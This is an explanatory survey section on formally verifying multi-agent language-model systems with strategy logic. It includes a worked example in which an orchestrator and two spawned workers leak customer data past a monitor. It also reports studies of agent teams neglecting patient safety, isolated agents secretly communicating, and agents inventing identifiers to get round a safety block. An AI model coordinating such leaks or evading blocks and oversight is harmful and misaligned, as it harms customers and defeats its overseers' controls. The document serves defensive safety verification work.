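Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, describe a language-model agent's decisions as a function from its history of actions and observations to its next action. An ATL strategy for an agent that observes only part of the system's state has the same form. A trained agent's policy is therefore one of the strategies its actions allow, or a random mixture of such strategies if the model samples its outputs.

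Which strategy it is matters when the delegator d can force a goal together with its sub-agents but not while they act freely, since the result then depends on what they do. There are several ways to narrow this down, and each requires different knowledge:

| Approach | What the analyst must know about the sub-agents |
|---|---|
| ATL with explicit strategies | The exact strategy of each one |
| ATL with irrevocable strategies | Only that each keeps to the strategy it starts with |
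| Verification of neural agents | The weights of each network and the inputs it can receive |
| Probabilistic ATL | How likely each action is in each situation |
| Rational verification | What each one wants, and that it pursues this rationally |

### Fixing what a sub-agent does

Walther and co-authors extended ATL so that formulas can name particular strategies. In their logic, ATLES, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ρ ψ means that coalition A can force ψ while certain agents follow the strategies that ρ assigns them. This gives the same answers as building the sub-agents' programs into the transition rule, but the analyst can compare programs by changing the formula instead of the model.

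Someone still has to supply the strategies. Yadav and Sardina (2012), in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, derive them from an agent's plans. Their agents have a library of rules, each with a condition, an action and a goal. In their gold-mining example, one rule tells the agent to pick up the gold if it is standing next to it and wants the gold at the depot. An agent may use only strategies that result from applying its rules to its goals. The researchers can then write the gap between strategy and policy as a formula:

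⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ → ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ω,ϱ φ

Here ω lists the agents' capabilities and ϱ their goals. The formula is false if the task is physically feasible for A but its members lack the know-how or the motivation. Suppose d and its sub-agent s both want the door open, but the only rule either has is "if the door is closed, press left". The formula is then false because these two will never open the door, even though two agents could. A trained network has no library of rules like this for an analyst to read.

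The variant of ATL by Ågotnes and colleagues doesn't require the analyst to know the sub-agents' strategies in advance. Its strategies are irrevocable, so agents can't switch them at nested operators, which suits a model whose weights stay fixed during a run. The formula being checked still means only that suitable strategies exist.

The variant is also sensitive to details that ATL ignores. In an example from the same paper, agent 2 first chooses between two states, and agent 1 then decides whether p will hold. Agent 1 can commit to making p true from one state and false from the other, which gives agent 2 control over p. No ATL formula distinguishes the two states, so a modeller might merge them for simplicity. Agent 1's strategy then has to treat both choices alike, and agent 2 loses its control. If agent 2 is a delegator giving an instruction and agent 1 is an obedient sub-agent, the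 merged model no longer records which instruction was given.

### Sub-agents that are neural networks

Anyone who has a network's weights has its exact program, even if they don't understand it. In 2020, Akintunde, Botoeva, Kouvaros and Lomuscio studied how to verify systems whose agents contain neural networks. A common method applies to networks of ReLU units, which compute max(0, z). Each unit is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z. Once we fix which units are on, the network is a linear function.

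Suppose s reads a sensor value x between 0 and 1 and presses the right button if this is positive:

max(0, 2x − 1) − max(0, x − 0.7)

We want to know whether s presses right for every reading of at least 0.6. There are two cases:

- From 0.6 to 0.7, only the first unit is on. The result is 2x − 1, which is at least 0.2.
- From 0.7 to 1, both units are on. The result is x − 0.3, which is at least 0.4.

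So s presses right for all of these readings, and d can open the door by pressing left. Testing individual readings can't prove this, because there are infinitely many.

For larger networks, a solver can treat the question as a set of linear inequalities with one yes-or-no variable per unit. A ten-step plan needs ten copies of each network, so two agents with 50 units each give 1,000 units and up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, although a solver can often rule out many at once. The analyst also has to describe every input the network might receive. For a language model, that includes anything another agent might write to it.

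### When success is only likely

Probabilistic ATL replaces certainty with a stated probability. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues, 2025) defines it for agents that may choose their actions at random. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≥ᵖ ψ is true if the group of agents A has a joint strategy that achieves the goal ψ with probability at least p, whatever strategies the other agents use. In the door example without idling, the formula is true for the coin-tossing agent and the goal "eventually open", even with p = 1.

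Kurpiewski and colleagues build a model of a suborbital rocket from real flight data and apply the logic to it. They ask, for instance, whether the control system can keep the rocket within safe bounds with a given probability. An analyst could estimate a sub-agent's behaviour in a similar way, by running it many times and counting how often it takes each action.

However, the counts may not be enough. Suppose s pressed right in the first step of 90 out of 100 trials and idled in the rest. If s makes a fresh random choice at each step, d can keep pressing left, and the door opens within three steps with probability 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%. But if s idled because it misread its instructions, it may idle at every later step too, and the probability then stays at 90% however long d waits. To tell these cases apart, the analyst has to watch s for several steps in a row.

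Measured rates can also change when somebody tries to change them. If the model gives s a fixed 90% chance of pressing right, no outsider in the model can lower it, but a real outsider might be able to do so by sending s a misleading message.

### Sub-agents with goals of their own

Rational verification starts from what the agents want and checks what happens in equilibrium, where no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy. An outcome may hold in some equilibria but not in others, even when all the agents want the same thing.

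Suppose d and s both want the door to open in the next step. Three of the nine combinations of actions are equilibria: d presses left and s right, d presses right and s left, or both idle. The last is an equilibrium because neither agent can open the door by changing only its own action. If s wants the door to stay closed, no equilibrium opens it, because s could keep it closed by idling. The ATL result is the same whatever s wants, because d and s can open the door together.

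*Delegating Decisions in Strategic Settings*, by Kraus and Wooldridge, uses equilibria to study delegation. A principal must assign decisions to agents who will then act selfishly and independently. The problem is whether the principal can assign the decisions so that its own goal holds in equilibrium.

For example, suppose the principal wants the door open and can assign each button to a different agent. Agent 1 wants someone to press the left button, agent 2 wants someone to press the right one, and neither cares about anything else. If each controls the button it cares about, the only equilibrium is that both press and the door opens. If the principal swaps the buttons, neither agent's own choice affects what it cares about, so one equilibrium is that nobody presses. In ATL, the two agents can force the door open under either arrangement.

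This approach is hard to apply to trained agents because the analyst has to know their goals. The agents may also fail to act on goals they share, as some of the experiments below show.

### Delegation as commitment

Game theorists have long argued that sending a delegate with binding instructions can be an advantage if the other side knows the instructions. This advantage is different from being able to force more outcomes.

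Suppose d is using a machine that an outsider, o, could claim. If o leaves it alone, d gets 4 and o gets 1. If o claims it, d can share the machine, which gives each of them 2, or contest the claim, which locks the machine and gives both 0. On its own, d would share, because 2 is better than 0. A rational o expects this and claims the machine. Now suppose d puts a delegate in charge that contests every claim, and o finds out. Claiming the machine would give o 0, so o does better by leaving it alone.

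| | d decides for itself | The delegate contests every claim |
|---|---|---|
| What a rational o does | claims the machine | leaves it alone |
| What d then gets | 2 | 4 |
| What d is sure to get whatever o does | 2 | 0 |
| Can d force o to leave the machine alone? | no | no |

The delegate doubles what d gets against a rational opponent, but reduces what d can guarantee against every opponent from 2 to 0. A commitment only removes options, as with the driver who rules out the country road in the earlier Cartesian frames example, so its advantage depends entirely on how o responds. If o has not heard of the instructions, or believes that d will withdraw them, o claims the machine and both get nothing.

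An ATL check would correctly show that d has gained no power to force the outcome. An analyst worried about threats therefore also needs to compare the equilibria with and without the delegate.

### How teams of language models behave

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on tasks that a pair can certainly complete. Each of the 652 tasks gives two agents one feature each to add to the same software project. The agents work on separate copies of the code and can message each other at any time. They succeed if their changes can be merged and the result passes the tests for both features. The researchers wrote a joint solution for every group of features, so a winning joint strategy always exists. For instance, one agent could submit the whole solution and the other nothing.

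Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that had to add both features itself. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Exchanging messages made no significant difference to the agents' success, although it reduced conflicting edits. In one case, two agents agreed on which lines each would change but never discussed which values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% an agent acted as if its partner's announced work did not exist, in 32% an agent broke a commitment, and in 26% communication broke down, for example when a question went unanswered.

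These models date from 2025, but newer ones have similar problems. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 people. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient. Each system therefore had to decide which goal mattered more.

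The teams tended to sacrifice the patients. This table shows how much smaller a share of sepsis cases the team's program caught, in percentage points:

| Anthropic model | Shortfall compared with a single agent |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 |
| Opus 4.1 | about 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 |

Mythos Preview was the most capable of the five models. Yet on another task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, it had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. So neither a model's capability nor its result on one task predicts how a team will do on another.

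Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Because the programmers kept to their own modules, often none of them tested the complete program, or one noticed the missed patients but left the problem to others. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours explained less of the gap on the recommender task.

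Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification and make one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety. The programmers already shared a workspace and had tools for editing files, so this remedy changed the team's policy without giving it any new actions. An ATL check would therefore give the same result before and after.

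A team may also do things that a single agent would refuse to do. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than single agents across 12 tasks. When some members of a simulated consultancy refused to work on a proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. A refusal that would end a single agent's project may only remove one member from a team. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale, and 2.27 points higher when refusals were excluded. Tests of a model on its own are therefore poor evidence of what it will do as a sub-agent.

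### When each agent serves someone else

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people and share a resource. Their 77 scenarios compare such teams with one coordinator that serves everyone. In one environment, between 4 and 16 researchers share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. The scores are percentages of the best achievable result:

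| Model | One coordinator | Separate agents that can talk | Separate agents that cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

In larger teams, many agents never did anything. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

In another environment, agents placed group orders or made bookings, and one user had a special request. The agent that placed the order was sent this request in 94–99% of runs, but had it in its context in time in only 47–67%. A model in which messages arrive instantly would not show this problem. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, the request was honoured in 73% of reruns, compared with 46% without the block.

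Simple instructions could also make a large difference. In a clinic where agents had to find urgent appointments, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70.5% of cases, and the coordinator in 84.3%. Telling every agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call raised the teams' rate to 95.3%. Failures like these show what a team does under its current instructions, but they are weak evidence that it couldn't do better.

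Agents with the same policy can also crowd into the same option, like the identical copies at the door. In an experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine jobs remained, and the agents could choose between an option with room for six and another with room for two. In all 24 runs where the agents shared a record of an earlier success, they all chose the larger option and completed six jobs, although eight were possible.

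### Do teams ever win at equal compute?

Teams of agents sometimes outperform single agents. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, with the same tools and matched limits on total reasoning rounds. On financial analysis, teams with a central coordinator scored 0.631 on average, compared with 0.349 for single agents. On planning tasks in a Minecraft environment, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

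The researchers attribute the contrast to the structure of the tasks. Financial analysts can research several sources in parallel. The planning tasks often needed only a few steps in a fixed order, so dividing them up used the budget on messages.

In the financial result, delegation nearly doubled the score but did not necessarily enlarge what the system can force. The single agent had more rounds to itself, so in principle it could have made the same searches one after another, provided it could keep track of the results. An ATL check might therefore correctly show that the team added no power.

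Most comparisons at equal compute favour single agents. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) audited nine studies and found that teams were on average 0.042 less accurate than single-agent baselines that drew several samples or had a matched budget. In one of those studies, a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, which beat a single answer (67.0%) but not a majority vote over five independent answers (74.7%). *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents matched or beat teams given the same number of reasoning tokens. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team only tied with a single agent despite using two to three times as much compute.

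Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a simple model of how discussion can do harm. Let p be the share of agents with the right answer. In each round, a wrong agent corrects itself with probability c, and a right agent changes to a wrong answer with probability m. The share of right answers then changes by:

(1 − p)c − pm

This is negative whenever p is greater than c/(c + m). If c is 20% and m is 10%, the threshold is two thirds, so a group that starts at 80% falls to 76% after one round. In ATL, the members could ignore unhelpful messages, but trained agents often don't.

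### Which way each failure biases the check

A check can have the wrong list of agents as well as the wrong strategies. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another. A check that treats such agents as separate coalitions leaves out what they can do together.

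| What happens in reality | How the ATL check errs |
|---|---|
| The sub-agents never find or follow the winning joint strategy | It overstates what they will achieve |
| They succeed nearly always, but not with certainty | It understates what they will achieve |
| Outsiders give way to a delegate's fixed instructions | It understates the delegator's influence |
| Delegation leads a system to use abilities it already had | It finds no gain, although behaviour changes |
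| Agents outside the modelled coalition cooperate with it | It understates what the coalition can force |

When an outcome is harmful, overstating a system's power is safer than understating it, so an analyst should leave the sub-agents' strategies unrestricted and include every agent that might cooperate in the coalition. Limiting the sub-agents to the clumsy behaviour seen in experiments would make the result less cautious, because a new instruction or a better model could correct that behaviour.

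The same error is dangerous when the outcome is a safeguard. In ATL, the sepsis team can force the safety goal because it could have caught every case by writing a program that treats everyone, but the programs it actually wrote missed many patients. The analyst should instead treat the sub-agents as outsiders and check whether the delegator can ensure safety whatever they do. If it can't, the safeguard depends on how the sub-agents actually behave, so the analyst has to verify or test them as a team.

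## Can the check be run on a real system of AI agents?

To check a real deployment, an analyst first has to describe it as a finite model. A language model can write endlessly many texts, but the analyst only has to record the tool calls they lead to. *SoK* (2026), which examines how attackers can exploit AI agents, suggests treating a language model's outputs as free choices. In ATL, this means each agent may take any action available to it, so the analyst doesn't have to predict what it will do.

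### Modelling a small deployment

Suppose a company uses an orchestrator, d, to write public reports. It can open a file of customer data and publish text online, but customer data must not appear online. As a safeguard, d loses internet access as soon as it opens the file. It can also start up to two workers, which can publish text but cannot open the file. The agents share a folder, and a monitor can cut one worker's connection in each step.

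The analyst starts with the state variables, which must cover everything that affects the agents' options or the harmful outcome:

| Variable | Possible values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Has d opened the file? | no, yes | 2 |
| Does the folder contain customer data? | no, yes | 2 |
| Worker 1 | dormant, active without the data, active with the data | 3 |
| Worker 2 | the same | 3 |
| Is customer data online? | no, yes | 2 |
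| Tool calls left in the budget | 0 to 8 | 9 |

This gives 648 combinations. If worker 1 always starts before worker 2, only 91 of them can occur. For example, no worker can have the data before d has opened the file.

The tool calls become actions:

- The orchestrator can idle, open the file, save the data to the folder, publish or start a worker.
- An active worker can idle, load the folder's contents or publish.
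- The monitor can idle, cut worker 1's connection or cut worker 2's.

Each state has at most 5 · 3 · 3 · 3 = 135 joint actions, so the transition table has at most 91 · 135 = 12,285 entries.

The transition rule also has to resolve conflicts between actions. Here, a worker's attempt to publish fails if the monitor cuts its connection in the same step. Each tool call uses one unit of the budget, even if it fails. If the agents make more calls than the budget allows, none goes through. Since the budget is part of the state, ordinary ATL is enough.

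The harmful outcome is "eventually, customer data is online". In the baseline, d cannot force it, because opening the file ends its internet access. It can't force it in the spawning model either if the workers are free, since they may idle. But d and both workers can force it together:

1. The orchestrator opens the file.
2. It saves the data to the folder.
3. It starts worker 1.
4. It starts worker 2 while worker 1 loads the data.
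5. Worker 2 loads the data.
6. Both workers publish it, and the monitor can stop only one of them.

This plan uses exactly 8 calls. It follows a fixed timetable, so it works even if the workers see very little, as long as they can count steps. The analyst can now change one part of the model at a time:

| Version of the deployment | Can d and its workers force the data online? |
|---|---|
| Two workers, 8 calls | yes |
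| Two workers, 7 calls | no |
| One worker, any budget | no |
| Two workers, 5 calls, with data allowed in their starting instructions | yes |
| Any number of workers, any budget, but loading the data also ends internet access | no |

With one worker, the monitor can cut that worker's connection at every step. The fourth version shows why the analyst has to declare every channel. If d can put the data in the workers' instructions, it doesn't need the folder, and a budget of 7 calls is no longer safe.

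The last version repairs the safeguard by making the restriction follow the data. According to *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026), delegation can widen authority without explicit rules for passing restrictions on. Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a system that limits the permissions and budget an agent hands on, and checks each request against earlier actions. This is meant to catch cases like the one above, where every call is permitted but the combination is not.

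The model treats each tool call as instantaneous, but real agents may spend seconds or minutes composing one. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) describes an agent that reads a trip date of 14 June and starts writing a flight booking. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June, and the agent books the wrong flight. To include such errors, an analyst can split each call into a start and a finish and add a variable for what the agent read at the start.

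### Making the model smaller

Real deployments have many more variables. Tracking whether the agents have changed each of thirty files already gives 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion. Counting interchangeable workers instead of naming them reduces the number of states, but the analyst often also has to merge states that differ only in details.

In the example, we can replace the exact number of calls left in the budget with two values, "some left" and "none left". This merges states and reduces the model from 91 to 34. With a budget of 1,000 calls, the exact model would have 16,955 states and the merged model would still have 34. But the merged model no longer shows whether a given call uses up the budget.

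The analyst can deal with this uncertainty by running two checks:

- The *upper* check gives the coalition every move it might have and the outsiders only the moves they certainly have. It also settles uncertain results in the coalition's favour. If the coalition still cannot force the goal, it cannot do so in the exact model.
- The *lower* check does the reverse. If the coalition can force the goal even then, it can also do so in the exact model.

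If we gave everyone every possible move, neither a "yes" nor a "no" would be reliable. The outsiders might stop a coalition that would succeed in reality, or the coalition might succeed only by using a move it doesn't have. The merged states also have to agree on the facts in the goal, so we can't merge a state where the data is online with one where it isn't.

*Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (2023) uses "may" and "must" transitions to describe the merged model. A must transition leads from one merged state to another only if every original state in the first has a matching transition into the second. A may transition needs only one such original state.

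In the example, the two checks give these results:

| Workers | Upper check | Lower check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | no | no | no, whatever the budget |
| Two | yes | no | unknown |

With one worker, the monitor can prevent publication even if the budget never runs out. With two workers, the upper check assumes that the budget lasts, and the lower check assumes that the first call may exhaust it. The verdict is "unknown" because "some left" covers both 8 calls, which are enough, and 7, which are not. The analyst can replace "some left" with the exact number of calls and check again. Until then, the analyst should treat the leak as possible.

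A verdict can also be unknown because the analyst lacks information about the system. *SAT-Based ATL Satisfiability Checking* (2020) uses partly specified agents, whose actions can be available, unavailable or undefined in each state. It then builds models that overestimate and models that underestimate what these agents can do. An analyst could describe a worker with undocumented permissions as a partly specified agent.

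Jamroga and colleagues allow further truth values, such as "inconsistent" for a fact on which two sources disagree. Their method translates the problem into several ordinary ATL checks, so the amount of computation grows only linearly with the number of truth values. They warn that when agents have limited views, an abstraction may have to be very coarse to be effective, and can then lose the information needed to decide the answer.

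The check can also be approximated when agents see only part of the state. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) bounds the exact answer from below and above with two easier checks. The upper check lets the agents use strategies that depend on the whole state. For formulas about single agents, both checks take time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula.

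### How large a model can the tools handle?

MCMAS checks plain ATL, for which the cost is polynomial in the size of the full transition table. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025), in *ATL\*AS*, present a tool for the more expressive ATL\*. It can list states one by one (the explicit method) or store whole sets of them in a compact form (the symbolic method). On a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory, they measured these times for runs of finite length:

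| Method | States in the model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | nearly 500,000 | over 27 hours |
| Symbolic | over 3 million | under 1.5 hours |

Checking infinite runs took much longer, often by several orders of magnitude. Long formulas were also a problem. In one test, the tool could not translate goals that described 19 or more successive stages.

The number of states is only a rough guide to difficulty. On a scheduling problem with 257 states, ATL\*AS took 21 seconds, but MCMAS-SL[1G], an extension of MCMAS for part of strategy logic, took almost 17 hours. Plain ATL is much easier to check, so ordinary MCMAS doesn't have this limit.

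Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli also modelled an attacker and two automated defenders on a network of five servers. Like the example above, their model records permissions, a shared budget and what has happened to each machine. It also records the number of steps taken and each defender's level of suspicion about each server. Checks on models with more than a million states took less than an hour. Repeating the check with different budgets showed that the defenders needed 10 to 14 units to guarantee that a server would not stay compromised, depending on how the defenders judged suspicious activity.

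These budgets may be too low for real defenders. The model uses suspicion levels to restrict which actions a defender may take, but the defender can still choose among the allowed actions based on things it cannot see.

*VITAMIN* (2024) presents a tool of the same name that keeps logics separate from models, so developers can add a new logic without rebuilding the rest. One method built on it searches for strategies of limited size, but its largest published tests had only 50 states, fewer than even the small deployment above.

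### Getting help from language models

An analyst also has to write the formula, and a wrong formula can give false reassurance. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, tested whether language models can translate plain-language requirements into ATL and ATL\*. Experts wrote 1,100 requirements with matching formulas, and the researchers set aside 218 of them for testing. These are some of the results:

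| Model | Correct without examples in the prompt | Correct with examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.4% | 85.6% |
| Qwen-Coder-7B | 29.8% | 46.3% |
| Qwen-Coder-7B, trained on this task | 83.9% | 84.4% |

A small model that a company can run on its own computers did about as well as GPT-5.4, but both got about one formula in seven wrong. The percentages are estimates, because another language model judged whether a differently worded formula had the right meaning. That model agreed with human experts on 81.8% of a sample that deliberately included many disputed cases.

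Some requirements are ambiguous. In the dataset, "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area" has two correct translations, one about each rover separately and one about all of them as a coalition. The same ambiguity could hide the leak in our example. "The agents cannot put customer data online" is true if it means that no agent can force this alone, but false if it means that they cannot force it together. Someone therefore has to check which coalition the formula names.

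Language models can also propose strategies for a checker to verify. The experiment by Aruta and colleagues described earlier had a 92% success rate on 1,411 test cases. The checker rejected the language model's strategy in 41 cases, and in another 72 the model found no strategy, although one might have existed.

The method also runs a preliminary ATL check, which can settle some negative cases because a coalition with no winning strategy of any size has no small one.

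### What researchers have verified for language-model agents

No published work appears to have used ATL to check a system of language-model agents that spawns its own sub-agents. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. Only two of them verified multi-agent systems, and neither used ATL. One combined the tasks of several robots into a single automaton, and the other treated a language model as a source of free choices within one finite-state machine.

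Such methods can show that a bad run is possible, but not who can force or prevent it. In our example, the data can get online even with one worker if the monitor does nothing. A search for bad runs would therefore flag both the one-worker and the two-worker systems, even though the monitor can always stop a single worker.

Other tools check the structure of a workflow before it runs. AgentProof, one of the systems in the review, found that 55% of 18 workflows violated a rule about human approval. It can check graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second. *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks* (2026) also uses rules to detect unsafe combinations of agents, including cases where one agent calls several others. Dantas and colleagues point out that static methods need a complete workflow in advance, but most deployed agents plan as they go. A model with a spawn action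 can cover every workflow the agents might create within its limits, but it needs more states. The verified systems in the review handled plans of only 5 to 30 actions.

Many developers instead block unsafe actions while the agents are running. In one study of two open-weight models, a safety system blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the system blocked one route, the agents tried others, such as inventing user identifiers. Dantas and colleagues rate this evidence as very uncertain because nobody has replicated the exact figures. But the study illustrates why an analyst needs to know both which calls a block stops and what the agents can still force afterward.

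Negotiation between agents would be a natural use for ATL, because each side wants guarantees that hold whatever the other does. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) know of no work that uses ATL model checking to test whether language-model agents follow a negotiation protocol. They instead use a lighter method, checking each message against the protocol's rules before delivering it. This is fast enough for a live system, but it does not explore everything the agents could do over a longer exchange.
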